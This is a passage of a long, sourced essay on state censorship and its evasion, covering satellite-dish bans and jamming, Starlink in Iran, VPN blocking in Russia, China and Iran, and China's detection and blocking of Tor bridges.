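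In October 2025 Ezzatollah Zarghami, a former head of the state broadcaster, wrote in the government's newspaper that the ban had become "obsolete" and "is no longer enforced". Iran International, one of the banned channels, reported this approvingly in *Iran's defunct bans, from satellite dishes to the veil* (2025). Iran has not yet reached the threshold of half the peak, so its suppression lag is more than thirty years and still growing.

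### Jamming, and leaning on the satellite's owner

*Interference leaves broadcasters in a jam* describes two ways a state can jam satellite television. In uplink jamming, a ground station sends the satellite a strong signal on the frequency the broadcaster uses to reach it. The satellite relays the mixture, so the picture fails everywhere, even in countries that don't object to the channel. The jamming can also disrupt other channels on the same satellite. In downlink jamming, transmitters on the ground drown out the signal at nearby dishes. This only affects the surrounding area, so the state needs equipment in every town it wants to cover, as the Soviet Union did with its local shortwave jammers.

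Iran's jamming of Persian-language channels goes back to 2003, according to the London group Small Media, whose findings Tehran Bureau published. BBC Persian television went on the air in January 2009, and interference began five months later, on 12 June, the day of the disputed presidential election. Two days after that, the BBC's Peter Horrocks called the interference the heaviest yet and said technicians had traced it to Iran (quoted in Slattery 2009, *Iran*).

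The BBC responded by moving to more satellites, and viewers had to adjust their dishes slightly to receive the new signal (Digital TV Europe, *BBC responds to BBC Persian interference*). Jamming resumed on 20 December 2009 (Gupta 2009, *BBC Persian television broadcasting*) and again in July 2011, when the channel was also available on three other satellites and online (*BBC World Service statement*, 2011). American broadcasters did the same in June 2009. The Broadcasting Board of Governors (2009), which then ran Voice of America, reported extra programmes and a 200 percent rise in people using its tools to get around web censorship.

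Iranian officials never accepted responsibility for the jamming, though some praised it. In May 2010 Mohammad Esmaeil Kowsari, a member of parliament's national security commission, said that "jamming is a power in our hands". Small Media collected comments from 54 viewers on one channel's internet forum. Some thought the interference followed news programmes or debates about the Supreme Leader. A viewer in Sari said it was worse in the city centre than in the suburbs, which points to downlink jamming. The sample is small, and the viewers were guessing at the cause.

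Jamming also put pressure on the satellite's owner. The French company Eutelsat said that it had worked to keep BBC Persian and Voice of America's Persian service on its Hot Bird satellites, but that jamming had interrupted both. When jamming also disrupts an operator's other customers, the operator has a commercial reason to move the targeted channel elsewhere, even if the jamming state doesn't ask it to. Star TV had a different incentive. In 1994 it dropped BBC news from the signal that covered China, and Murdoch later admitted that he had done so to win acceptance in Beijing. That decision removed the channel from every dish tuned to Star, which the Chinese police could not have done.

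Iran was vulnerable to the same kind of pressure because it also broadcast by satellite. In October 2012 Eutelsat dropped 19 Iranian state channels from Hot Bird under pressure from sanctions. Small Media doubted that this would reduce the jamming and feared that Iran would jam more in retaliation.

Jamming interrupted viewing, sometimes for weeks, but the audience came back. In GAMAAN's 2023 media survey, fourteen years after the first jamming, 37 percent of respondents said they followed BBC Persian at least sometimes.

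Engineers can also build resistance to jamming into the signal. Toosheh, run by the group NetFreedom Pioneers, sends computer files through an ordinary satellite television channel, and viewers record the broadcast and extract the files. During Iran's internet shutdown in 2026, it carried news, first-aid lessons and circumvention software. The operators add extra packets calculated from the rest of the file, so a receiver can rebuild missing pieces. According to TechRadar's *They can't block the sky*, the extra packets take up about 5 percent of the bandwidth normally and up to 30 percent during jamming. At 30 percent, a perfect code would let a viewer lose almost a third of the packets and still recover the whole file. Users can't send anything back through the system.

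### Cable in place of dishes, and channels worth watching

China shrank the foreign audience much more than Iran did, mainly because it offered a domestic substitute. It had more than 3,000 cable networks by the end of 1995, according to China Economic Review's *Of gates and gatekeepers*. From 1994 the government barred private individuals and foreign companies from running them. It let only one state company import foreign programmes, capped imports at about 2,200 titles a year and limited foreign material to 40 minutes between six and ten in the evening. The national broadcaster and 18 large stations distributed their own channels by satellite, and local networks could carry as much of this Chinese programming as they liked.

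The price difference must have helped. Most cable networks charged about $1 to $1.50 a month, while the cheapest dish in Tyler's report cost $570, enough for more than thirty years of cable. A household that mainly wanted soap operas had little reason to pay that much and risk a fine.

China Economic Review gave one estimate of 30 million Star viewers in 1993, and reported that a few years later only tourist hotels and foreigners' housing could legally receive it. An executive at CTN, a Mandarin satellite channel, put that channel's reach in China at "close to zero". The 30 million estimate looks high, since it would mean more than six viewers in each of Tyler's 4.8 million households, but Star's audience surely fell by more than half. That puts the suppression lag at roughly five years from Star's launch.

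Two Los Angeles Times reports make the Chinese success look less complete. The first, in March 1995, said the ban had met with virtually no success. The second, *China Launches Get-Tough Policy on Foreign Satellite TV Programming* (1999), reported that illegal dishes and decoders were plentiful and that cable operators themselves often relayed foreign shows such as *Baywatch*. These reports and the evidence of success can both be right, because the state had removed uncensored foreign channels from most homes while plenty of foreign entertainment and an illegal trade in dishes survived.

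Iran also tried to compete with satellite channels. The state broadcaster added a sports-heavy third channel and a breakfast show, *Good Morning Iran*, which the Los Angeles Times correspondent found heavy on clerics and port traffic. In the broadcaster's own 2009 research in Tehran, which Khiabani cites, 77 percent of respondents said the main reason for watching satellite was that domestic television was dull. In the mid-1990s, Persian speakers could find about two hours a week of foreign programming in their own language, from Voice of America, but by 2012 at least 120 Persian-language channels broadcast from abroad. In GAMAAN's 2023 survey, 54 percent followed Iran International at least sometimes and 36 percent followed state television.

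The Gulf monarchies chose to own the channels that people wanted. MBC, a satellite channel owned by a brother-in-law of the Saudi king, began broadcasting in Arabic from London in 1991. Satellite viewing spread in the Gulf from about the time of that year's war, around three years before Saudi Arabia restricted dishes. The Saudi Information Ministry banned their import and manufacture in March 1994, with fines of up to $133,000, according to *Saudi Arabian Satellite Dish Ban*. Dishes became ordinary on Saudi roofs despite the ban. Qatar's ruler paid for the launch of Al Jazeera in 1996, and MBC's owners launched Al Arabiya in response in 2003.

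Records of viewing in the early 1990s are too poor to identify a peak, so there is no reliable suppression lag for the Gulf. Satellite audiences there grew, while Gulf governments or people close to them came to own the leading Arabic channels. Such a channel protects its owner but may cause trouble for neighbouring states. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and three allies demanded that Qatar close Al Jazeera, and Qatar refused.

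### When a state lets people watch

A government may also decide that foreign television does it no harm. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested whether this was true in East Germany, the case Morozov cited. Hills and distance kept West German television out of much of the Dresden district in the southeast.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared regions instead, using a once-secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. About 98 percent of those outside the Dresden district watched West German television at least occasionally, against 32 percent inside it. If the regions were otherwise alike, the difference in their political attitudes must come from the difference in viewing:

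effect of watching = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

The denominator is about 0.66, so a 0.10-point gap between the regions implies an effect of about 0.15 points on people whose viewing depended on where they lived.

Watching West German television raised support for the regime by an estimated 0.15 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, or 11 to 15 percent. The researchers tested whether viewers were put off by the unemployment and crime they saw in the West or just enjoyed their evenings more. Watching raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It also slightly lowered attachment to West Germany, but that change was not statistically significant. Entertainment is therefore the better explanation.

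Applications to emigrate are consistent with the survey. Within the Dresden district, counties with no reception had 6.0 applications a year per thousand residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception.

The design depends on Dresden resembling other districts in every relevant way except television reception. Kern and Hainmueller checked 24 social and economic measures and the 1946 election results, found nothing unusual, and noted that East Germans seldom moved house. They got similar results from a 1984 survey and from Greifswald, another town with poor reception. But the evidence covers only young people in the last years of one country, and it measures the net effect of soap operas and news together. East Berlin had good reception but still had an above-average rate of emigration requests, so television was one influence among several.

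The regime also became more tolerant of Western television. In 1961 Communist youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west, but by the 1980s some 85 to 90 percent of East Germans watched Western television regularly. Officials in the town of Weissenberg, pleading to keep an illegal dish, wrote that residents had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country, though the officials had a motive to exaggerate. The Politburo largely legalized private dishes in August 1988.

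Fifteen months later the Berlin Wall fell. Kern's later work, including Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern's *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, found no evidence that West German television had mobilized the protesters. *Sometimes Less Is More* (2019) suggests that foreign broadcasts can still endanger a regime, because people who compare them with state news may notice the falsehoods and turn against it. A government can therefore tolerate foreign entertainment for years without trouble, then find in a crisis that people no longer believe its own news.

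### Satellite internet terminals in Iran

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, poses the same problem for states as television dishes did, but its terminals give access to the whole internet. They also transmit as well as receive, so the authorities can in principle locate them by their signals. Jammers can also attack the weak GPS signal that each terminal uses to find the satellites.

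Iran has never allowed Starlink terminals to be imported, so its ban came before ordinary use and the first-measure lag is zero. AGSIW's *30,000 Iranians Connected to the Internet by Starlink* compares the ban with the dish law of the 1990s. Using or owning a terminal carries six months to two years in prison, and importing one up to five years, according to Karymova (2026), citing Al Jazeera in the Russian state outlet Vesti.

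During the protests of January 2026 the government cut off the internet nationwide. Starlink was one of the few ways left to get online, though users reported serious interference. In October Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads Iran's National Cyberspace Centre, said that this had been the country's first operation to disable Starlink terminals and that it had succeeded completely, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). He was describing his own work nine months later and had an interest in scaring off buyers. Activists said at the time that they had used terminals after the shutdown began. If so, the operation did not succeed completely, though it may still have caused heavy disruption in some places.

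The police have also confiscated terminals, as they did dishes. On 30 November 2026 the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, called seized Starlink terminals lawful spoils and said that whoever captured them could decide how to use them, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls seized Starlink devices 'spoils of war'* (2026). Days earlier the Washington Post had reported that Iran's military had used Starlink. Baghaei neither confirmed nor denied the report.

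Smuggling Starlink equipment into Iran may get easier. Akbarpour (2026), in *Starlink next door could loosen Iran's grip on internet*, argues that legal sales in neighbouring countries could lower its price. Falling prices mattered a great deal for satellite television, where a dish set that cost around $500 in the early 1990s later sold for $100.

On 30 September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, interpreted this mainly as an attempt to deter people from buying Starlink terminals and found no other official repeating it. A power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while terminals on batteries or generators could stay online. Even if he meant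 to deter buyers, Hakami was admitting that the state can shut down only the networks it controls.

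## VPNs: making evasion costly instead of impossible

Unlike a satellite signal, VPN traffic must pass through domestic internet providers and international gateways, so a state can obstruct it at many more points. China, Russia and Iran have between them tried to obstruct it at nearly all of these points. Even so, more Russians used VPNs in 2026 than in 2022, when the government blocked Instagram and Facebook.

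### How a VPN works and where a state can obstruct it

A VPN app encrypts everything that leaves the user's phone or computer and sends it to a server, usually in another country. The server decrypts the request, fetches the page and returns it by the same route. The user's internet provider can see only encrypted data going to one foreign address. The visitor appears to the website to be wherever the server is.

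Companies use VPNs to connect staff to internal networks, which makes an outright ban expensive. Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), an explainer from an independent Russian news outlet, describes Russia's first step, a law that took effect on 1 November 2017. The law left VPNs legal but required them to block every site on the state's blacklist for their Russian users, which would have made a compliant VPN useless for reaching forbidden sites. Telecoms operators had to block any provider that refused. In March 2018 Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, also barred operators from explaining workarounds on the notices that replace blocked pages, as some had been doing.

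The regulator then targeted the places where people find and buy VPNs. It got a number of VPNs removed from Apple's App Store, according to Kolomychenko's *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* (2026). Russia banned VPN advertising in 2024. In 2026 the government ordered mobile operators to stop customers from adding money to their Apple accounts through their phone bills, which had been a popular way to pay for VPN subscriptions.

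A state can also block the VPN's servers once it has their addresses. Providers respond by renting servers at new addresses, and censors look for these by connecting to suspicious addresses themselves. China developed this technique, called active probing, against Tor. In the summer of 2026 Russia closed off one source of new addresses by forbidding Russian hosting companies to serve VPNs.

Deep packet inspection can find a VPN without knowing its address because common protocols such as OpenVPN and WireGuard open each connection in a recognizable way. Russia blocked these two and two others between the summer of 2023 and early 2024, and three more from late 2025, according to Re: Russia's *The Second War with Telegram*, an analysis of Russian internet control. Developers responded with protocols that imitate an ordinary secure connection to a permitted website, such as a page belonging to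 the Russian search company Yandex. Blocking everything that resembles this traffic would also cut off corporate systems and international bank connections.

States can penalize VPN providers or users. Under a 2025 Russian law, a VPN service that does not filter its traffic can be fined 50,000 to 5 million rubles (about $620 to $62,000), The Moscow Times (2025) reported. The Kremlin confirmed in April 2026 that using a VPN is still not an offence in itself, but since mid-2025 it has been an aggravating circumstance in some crimes. The founder of Amnezia VPN, a service popular in Russia, thought the 2025 law was mainly meant to frighten people into giving up.

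In April 2026, on the regulator's instructions, the websites of Russian government offices, banks and large online shops also began turning away visitors who had a VPN switched on. People could still use a VPN to read the foreign press, but they had to switch it off to check their bank balance.

A state's last resort is to cut international traffic altogether, because a VPN needs a path to a server abroad, however well it is disguised. Iran closed almost all such paths for 88 days in 2026.

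### China's rule against traffic that looks random

Some tools try to avoid detection by giving their traffic no recognizable features. Shadowsocks, which many Chinese users rely on, encrypts every byte it sends, including the first ones, so its traffic looks random. In early November 2021 China's national filtering system, known as the Great Firewall, began to block traffic because it looked random. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out the blocking rule by measuring which traffic got through.

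Ordinary encrypted traffic begins with data that does not look random. A secure web connection, for instance, opens with a standard greeting in which the two computers agree on how to encrypt the rest. The firewall examined the start of each connection and blocked it unless it had some mark of ordinary traffic, such as a familiar greeting, a lot of readable text, or an uneven mix of ones and zeros (random data contain about as many of each).

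Such a rule makes mistakes, so the firewall's operators limited the damage by applying it to a small part of the internet. The firewall checked only about 26 percent of connections, and only those going to popular data centres, where people tend to rent servers for circumvention. About 98 percent of the addresses the researchers scanned were unaffected. When the firewall blocked a connection, it kept the user from reaching the same server for three minutes. These figures come from a machine-written summary of the paper published by the makers of Lantern, a circumvention tool.

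Checking only a quarter of connections weakens a censor's blocking less than it seems to, because a person browsing the web makes many connections. If each connection has a 26 percent chance of triggering a block, the chance of getting through ten in a row is about 5 percent.

The researchers tested their version of the rule on live traffic at a university and found that it would have blocked about 0.6 percent of normal connections. Forbidden traffic is also rare, so these mistakes could outnumber the correct blocks. If one connection in a thousand came from a circumvention tool and the rule caught every one, applying it to all traffic would still block about six harmless connections for each forbidden one. Restricting the rule to certain data centres spared most businesses and households from these mistakes.

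The rule lasted sixteen months. According to Wu's later slides, the firewall began a different kind of blocking on 5 October 2022, aimed at tools that hide inside TLS, the standard encryption of the web. It stopped blocking fully encrypted traffic in this way on 15 March 2023. Wu pointed out that the new blocking began eleven days before a Communist Party congress, and that the old blocking ended two days after the session of parliament that gave Xi Jinping a third term as president. The timing suggests a connection, although China holds so many important meetings that some would fall near any date.

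Since 7 April 2024 the firewall has also blocked connections to chosen sites over QUIC, a newer protocol that encrypts even the first packet. The firewall has to decrypt that packet in every QUIC connection to read the site's name. Zohaib, Zao and colleagues found in *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* that this takes so much computing power that the blocking becomes less effective under even moderate traffic.

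### Whether small costs are enough

*Censored* (Roberts, 2018) argues that the firewall's operators may tolerate leaks they know about, or even find them useful. A little friction, which Roberts compares to a tax, is enough to keep political news from most people, and it attracts less attention than punishment does. Someone whose page fails to load may blame the connection and read something else, whereas an arrest shows everyone that the government has something to hide. In testimony to the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Roberts said that ordinary Chinese users are seldom punished for speech and that the control they typically meet is friction.

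It is harder to establish whether Chinese officials prefer a leaky firewall. They have kept spending on new ways to detect circumvention, which suggests they want fewer people to get through. But the claim that small obstacles deter most people doesn't depend on what the officials intended, and economists have tested something close to it.

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave roughly two thirds of them free access to a tool that bypassed the firewall. Nearly half of those who received access alone never used it, and hardly any of the rest spent time on blocked news sites, so money was not the main obstacle. Chen and Yang compared these students with others who had also received temporary encouragement, including payments tied to reading foreign news.

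Those students kept reading after the payments stopped. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a Stanford summary of the study, reports that newly exposed students were 42 percent more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 64 percent more likely to consider studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy and government. But they passed little of this on to other people, and in a simple model the economists built using that finding and the low initial demand, censorship held up even if many citizens gained access.

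The experiment only partly supports Roberts. Small obstacles deter people who expect little benefit, as Roberts says, but these students had free access and still did not look. They stayed away because they didn't know, or didn't care, what they were missing. Students at selective universities are also unusual, and most had no pressing reason to install the tool. A government can create such a reason by blocking something people already use every day.

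China blocked Instagram at the end of September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. By 30 September, four of the fifty most popular free apps in China were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*. In a 2018 article in the American Political Science Review, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied what the new VPN users did next. They compared views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages and the growth of Chinese-language Twitter accounts with the trends before the block.

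According to Lantern's summary of the article, the Wikipedia pages received about 160,000 more views on the day of the block than before. Much of the interest was in subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the country's leaders, which long-standing VPN users would already have looked up. By 1 November, Chinese-language Twitter accounts had gained 33,750 more followers than expected from the earlier trend. Hobbs and Roberts called this a gateway effect, because people who got a VPN to see photographs could then reach every other blocked site as well. One of the researchers told the Open Technology Fund that some of the newcomers were discussing the Hong Kong protests on Twitter about a day after joining.

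These findings are compatible with Chen and Yang's. Hobbs and Roberts measured totals, so a small fraction of Instagram's Chinese users could have produced all the extra views while the rest went back to looking at pictures of pop stars or stopped using Instagram. Their data also cover only a few weeks, which is too short to tell how many people kept their VPNs. The gateway effect is therefore better evidence of what a sudden block does than of how many people it changes. Roberts has since described crises and sudden, visible censorship as the "Achilles heel" of friction-based censorship (APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*).

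Most of the effort of using a VPN comes at the start, in finding it, installing it and learning to use it. Someone who has done this to regain one popular service can visit other blocked sites with almost no extra effort. Friction therefore works best when no single blocked site is worth the trouble of a VPN, and it weakens with each popular service the government blocks.

### Russia: a blocked service shrinks and the VPN audience grows

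Russia is a much larger example. When it began systematic online censorship in 2012, officials assumed that only a handful of people would bother to evade it, and for about a decade they were right. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, the government blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Russians installed VPN apps ten times as often that year as in 2021, according to CEPA (2026), a Washington research institute. From 2024 the government also slowed down YouTube.

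The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, has asked adults about VPNs since that year.

| Survey | Adults using a VPN | Latest restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 23% | Instagram, Facebook and Twitter blocked in March |
| March 2024 | 25% | Few new blocks of popular services |
| March 2025 | 36% | YouTube slowed |
| March 2026 | 36% | WhatsApp and Telegram restricted, hundreds of VPNs blocked |

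The first survey probably took place after the blocks of March 2022, so Levada has no figure from before the rush. Its later figures are probably too low, because by 2026 the state was campaigning against VPNs and people may not have admitted using one. Re: Russia raises the estimate to 45 percent or more. CEPA cites an analyst's model, based on VPN searches, that estimated up to 66 million users in April 2026. Surveys and search data have different weaknesses, but both put the share of Russians who use VPNs at more than a third.

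The blocked services themselves did worse. Levada Center's *The audience of Internet users, social networks, messengers and VPN services* (2024) reports that Instagram's audience fell from 31 percent of adults in 2021 to 14 percent in March 2024, and Facebook's from 9 percent to 1 percent. YouTube's fell from 37 percent to 21 percent in the year to March 2025, according to Levada Center's *Use of the Internet, social networks, messengers, artificial intelligence* (2025). If suppression means cutting a service's audience to below half its peak, Russia suppressed Instagram within about two years of blocking it, while YouTube still had just over half its peak audience.

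Kolomychenko gives a different impression, noting that Instagram and YouTube remain among the most popular sites in Russia. Some respondents may hide their use of Instagram, whose owner Russia has declared an extremist organization. But a site can lose more than half its audience and still have more than ten million users. Friction reduced the use of popular services, as Roberts would expect. It also left many people with VPNs, as the gateway effect predicts.

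Young people and critics of the president are more likely than other adults to use VPNs. In Levada Center's *Problems with access to Internet resources and using VPN* (2025), 62 percent of people under 24 used a VPN, compared with 36 percent of all adults. Nearly a third of adults had never heard of one. Among critics of the president, 46 percent used a VPN, but most critics still did not, and most VPN users probably want to watch videos or write to friends.

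#### The tightening of 2025 and 2026

A 2019 Russian law required every telecoms operator to install filtering devices that Roskomnadzor controls, and the rollout finished by 2023. In 2025 Roskomnadzor received a target of blocking VPNs with 92 percent effectiveness by 2030, and by February 2026 it had blocked 469 services, according to Human Rights Watch's *Digital Iron Curtain Falls on Internet Freedom Protection Day* (2026).

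Then it targeted the messaging apps too, and Russians sought more VPNs, downloading them from Google's store 9.2 million times in March 2026, fourteen times as often as a year earlier (Meduza's *Kommersant reports Russian users downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March* (2026)). Levada found no increase in the share of Russians using VPNs over the same year. People may have hidden their use, or the surge may have come too late in March to show in the survey. But many of the downloads must also have been replacements. When Roskomnadzor blocks a VPN, its customers install another, and each attempt adds to the download total without adding a user.

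Getting around Russia's internet blocks is now a daily inconvenience. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026), a Reuters report from Moscow, describes an interior designer who switches on a VPN to talk to friends on WhatsApp, then switches it off to buy a ticket from Russian Railways, which refuses VPN users. She uses a second phone, which holds only the state-backed messenger MAX, for messages from clients. Reuters' sources say even loyal officials carry several phones, and Vladimir Putin's special envoy Kirill Dmitriev posts regularly on X, which people in Russia can open only with a VPN.

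By making domestic sites refuse VPN users, the Russian government has made VPNs inconvenient several times a day, not just when people set them up. This is a cleverer deterrent than blocking one more protocol, but part of the burden falls on Russian companies. The change coincided with a 10 percent fall in internet traffic at Wildberries, Russia's largest online shop. Experts who spoke to the newspaper Kommersant expected such refusals to reduce use of the platforms more than the number of VPN users.

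The filters also have limited capacity. They could handle 382 terabits per second in 2025, and by mid-March 2026 industry sources said this was no longer enough. When the equipment overloads, it can let all traffic through unfiltered, so blocked services briefly work again. The government plans to raise capacity to 954 terabits per second by 2030 and has budgeted a record 60 billion rubles for filtering over the next three years, about $250 million a year at the 2025 exchange rate.

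Political damage has also limited the campaign. Putin's approval in the state pollster's surveys fell from 75 percent in February to below 66 percent in April, although rising prices, taxes and the war also contributed. That month Putin told lawmakers that concentrating only on bans was "counterproductive". The restraint ended after the parliamentary elections in September. Within about a week, ten VPN services reported a new round of blocking (Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026)).

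Officials now want to charge for the foreign traffic that VPNs create by relying on servers abroad. In the spring the digital ministry asked mobile operators to charge customers who use more than 15 gigabytes of foreign traffic a month, reportedly at 150 rubles per extra gigabyte. A person who used 30 gigabytes of foreign traffic would have paid 2,250 rubles, or about $28. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* describes a broader proposal from late October 2026, under which the state's filters would also cap foreign traffic on home connections. All of a VPN user's traffic looks foreign, including visits to Russian sites. Some of other people's traffic does too, because Russian pages often load fonts, images or videos from abroad.

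According to TechRadar's *Kremlin's war on the global web* (2026), some Russian users have formed cooperatives of dozens of relatives and friends to split the price of a private server, so one person with technical skill can serve many who have none. Kolomychenko expects a war of attrition that neither side clearly wins. Nine years after the 2017 law, and after more than four years of mass use, Russian VPN use has not yet fallen from its peak by any available measure, so its suppression lag cannot yet be measured.

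### Iran: filtering, then no connection at all

Iran went through the same stages earlier. It blocked one foreign service after another, and users gathered on Telegram. When the authorities blocked Telegram too in 2018, VPNs spread to the general public. Re: Russia, which compares the two countries, concludes that Iran's rulers lost this struggle. By the 2020s VPNs were common among Iranian internet users, and the blocks slowed people down without keeping them off Instagram or Telegram. Each new block had less effect, because most of the people it targeted already had a way around it.

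The government then shut down the internet, which VPNs cannot get around. The shutdown during the protests of January 2026 lasted 20 days. On 28 February, as the United States and Israel began air strikes, the government cut the country off again until 26 May. The American organization Freedom House called the second blackout the longest it had recorded in sixteen editions of its annual survey, according to *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026), a summary of that survey by the website VPNLab.

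A VPN can disguise traffic only if there is other traffic to hide among. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Iran's internet traffic stayed below 1 percent of its earlier level during the blackout. A few people could still reach the outside internet, some of them through Starlink terminals. Bitcoin activity linked to Iran fell to about 20 percent of its usual level at the start of the blackout and climbed back above 75 percent before it ended. This recovery is weak evidence about household access, because a few large traders with special access could account for it.

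The government stopped applying the blackout equally to everyone before it ended. By May, while it was still in force, internet providers were selling packages called "Internet Pro". Selective access makes a long shutdown less costly for the state, which can reconnect the businesses it needs and leave everyone else offline. If selective access becomes permanent, ordinary users will face a cost that no circumvention app can remove.

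On 26 May traffic returned to 40 percent of its peak for the year. A month later users said that the internet was slower than before the war and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even through various VPNs (Habibinia 2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*). The 88-day shutdown removed nearly all use, but it also stopped nearly everything else that people and companies do with foreign networks, and the government ended it. The degraded service that followed may be a better guide to what Iran can sustain. It is too early to tell whether that service will keep use below half of the pre-war level or people will adapt to it as they adapted to filtering.

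## Tor: detection and blocking measured in days

States have used many of the same countermeasures against the anonymity network Tor as against VPNs, though far fewer people use Tor. Tor provides the best evidence of how quickly censors react, because the Tor Project, the American non-profit that develops it, publishes its source code, planned changes and daily estimates of user numbers. Researchers can therefore compare the day a workaround appeared with the day a state blocked it.

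### How Tor works, and why its public list is an easy target

A VPN company can see both who its customers are and which sites they visit. Tor splits this information among volunteer-run computers called relays. The Tor program on the user's computer chooses a path through three relays and wraps each message in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the rest. The first relay has the user's address but not the destination, and the last has the destination but not the user's address.

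Tor needs a list of relays to choose a path. A few trusted servers called directory authorities publish this list, and anyone can download it. A censor can therefore order internet providers to discard all traffic to the addresses on it. In February 2012 there were only 2,819 relays, and few people needed those computers for anything else, so blocking them did little collateral damage. Fifield and Tsai (2016), in *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, add that Tor's own traffic is fairly distinctive and conclude that the basic version is poorly suited to evading censorship.

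Tor's developers had prepared for this by publishing a design in 2006 for bridges, relays that do not appear on the public list. A user who requests a bridge through a website or by email receives only a few addresses, so a censor cannot easily collect them all.

### China blocks the relays, then the bridges

On 25 September 2009, six days before the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic, China blocked the directory authorities and about 80 percent of the public relays, according to the Tor Project's *Tor partially blocked in China*. Bridge use in China grew 70-fold within a week. The Tor Project's *Picturing Tor censorship in China* inferred from this that there were more than 10,000 users, although it had only relative counts. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's designers, reported in *Tor partially blocked in China; change your relay's IP address?* (2009) that some bridges had already stopped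 working by 30 September.

The following February, Andrew Lewman of the Tor Project wrote in *Tor in China* (2010) that the censors seemed to update their blocklist once a quarter and that bridges still worked. In early March the firewall blocked many bridges, along with the relays it had missed, and the number of people using bridges fell by more than two thirds (Lewman 2010, *Drop Tor users via bridges by over 2/3*). The censors had apparently collected the addresses from the website that handed them out, according to the Tor Project's *March 2010 Progress Report* (2010). Bridges had lasted about five months as a workaround for large numbers of people.

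Chinese experts told the Tor Project that the censors were tightening controls on every circumvention tool, not just Tor, as sensitive anniversaries approached (Tor Project's *China blocking Tor*).

### Active probing

On 4 October 2011 a user reported that even unpublished bridges stopped working within minutes of someone in China connecting to them. The firewall had begun active probing, in which it connected to each suspected server to see whether it responded like a Tor bridge. Censors now also use this method against VPNs. To investigate, Winter and Lindskog (2012, *How China Is Blocking Tor*) set up private bridges in Singapore and Sweden and connected to them from a rented server in China.

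When a Tor program opened a connection, it sent a list of the encryption methods it supported, and no other program appeared to send the same list. When filters at the edge of China's network found this list in outgoing traffic, the firewall apparently added the destination server's address to a queue. About every fifteen minutes, computers in China worked through the queue and tried to start a Tor session with each address. If the attempt succeeded, the firewall blocked the server.

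Probing makes blocking more accurate because the firewall blocks a server only after a scanner confirms that it runs Tor. The filter therefore only has to flag servers that might be running Tor.

Bridge operators could not block all the scanners without also blocking the Chinese users their bridges were meant to serve. Winter and Lindskog attracted 3,295 scans in 17 days. One address made half of them, and nearly all the rest came from addresses that appeared only once. Those addresses belonged to China's two big state-run internet providers, mostly in ranges that the providers assign to ordinary customers.

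The system was thorough but needed constant upkeep. The researchers' server in China could reach only 47 of the 2,819 public relays, and three days later it could reach just one of those 47. But when the researchers hid a blocked bridge from the scanners, the firewall unblocked it after about twelve hours. Probing also stopped for about three days in late January 2012, during the Chinese New Year holiday, and the number of bridge users in China jumped until probing resumed. Winter and Lindskog suspected the pause was planned maintenance.

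### Timing the blocks

Tor's developers responded with pluggable transports, which are add-ons that disguise Tor's traffic. One of them, obfs4, makes the data look random. Its servers respond only to users who know a secret that comes with the bridge's address, so a scanner without the secret learns nothing. (Random-looking traffic later became a reason for blocking in itself, under the Chinese rule of 2021.)

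Tor Browser, which most people use to access Tor, comes with several built-in obfs4 bridges that users can select from a menu. *Detecting Censor Detection* (Fifield, Tsai and Zhong, 2017) cites research finding that more than 90 percent of bridge users relied on built-in bridges. The bridges' addresses are in the browser's public source code, so one would expect a capable censor to block them at once.

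To find out whether censors blocked new Tor bridges, the researchers had computers in the United States, China and Iran try to connect to each one every twenty minutes. The tests began in December 2015 and ran for a little over a year, with Kazakhstan added near the end. If the American computer couldn't connect either, the bridge had broken down rather than been blocked.

| First public release | New bridges | Blocked in China | Full days open |
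|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2015 | 1 | 22 December | 7 |
| 27 January 2016 | 6 | 29 January | 2 |
| 5 February 2016 | 2 | 23 February | 18 |
| 18 March 2016 | 4 | 29 March | 10 |
| 26 April 2016 | 3 | 1 June | 35 |
| 16 September 2016 | 6 | 22 September (3 of the 6) | 6 |

The median delay was 8.5 days. Together, the six batches were open for 78 of the 282 days between the first release and the last block. Someone in China who relied only on newly built-in bridges could therefore have connected a little over a quarter of the time.

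The firewall blocked the bridges of each batch within minutes of one another, always on a weekday between 10 a.m. and 5 p.m. Beijing time, which suggests that a person did part of the work. In September 2016 the firewall missed a bridge that was offline at the time, and it did not block the bridge when it came back. The censors had probably run the new browser and noted which addresses it contacted. They could have found the addresses much sooner in Tor's public list of proposed changes, where one batch had appeared eight weeks before the block. They also left bridges that came only with Orbot, the Android version of Tor, unblocked for months.

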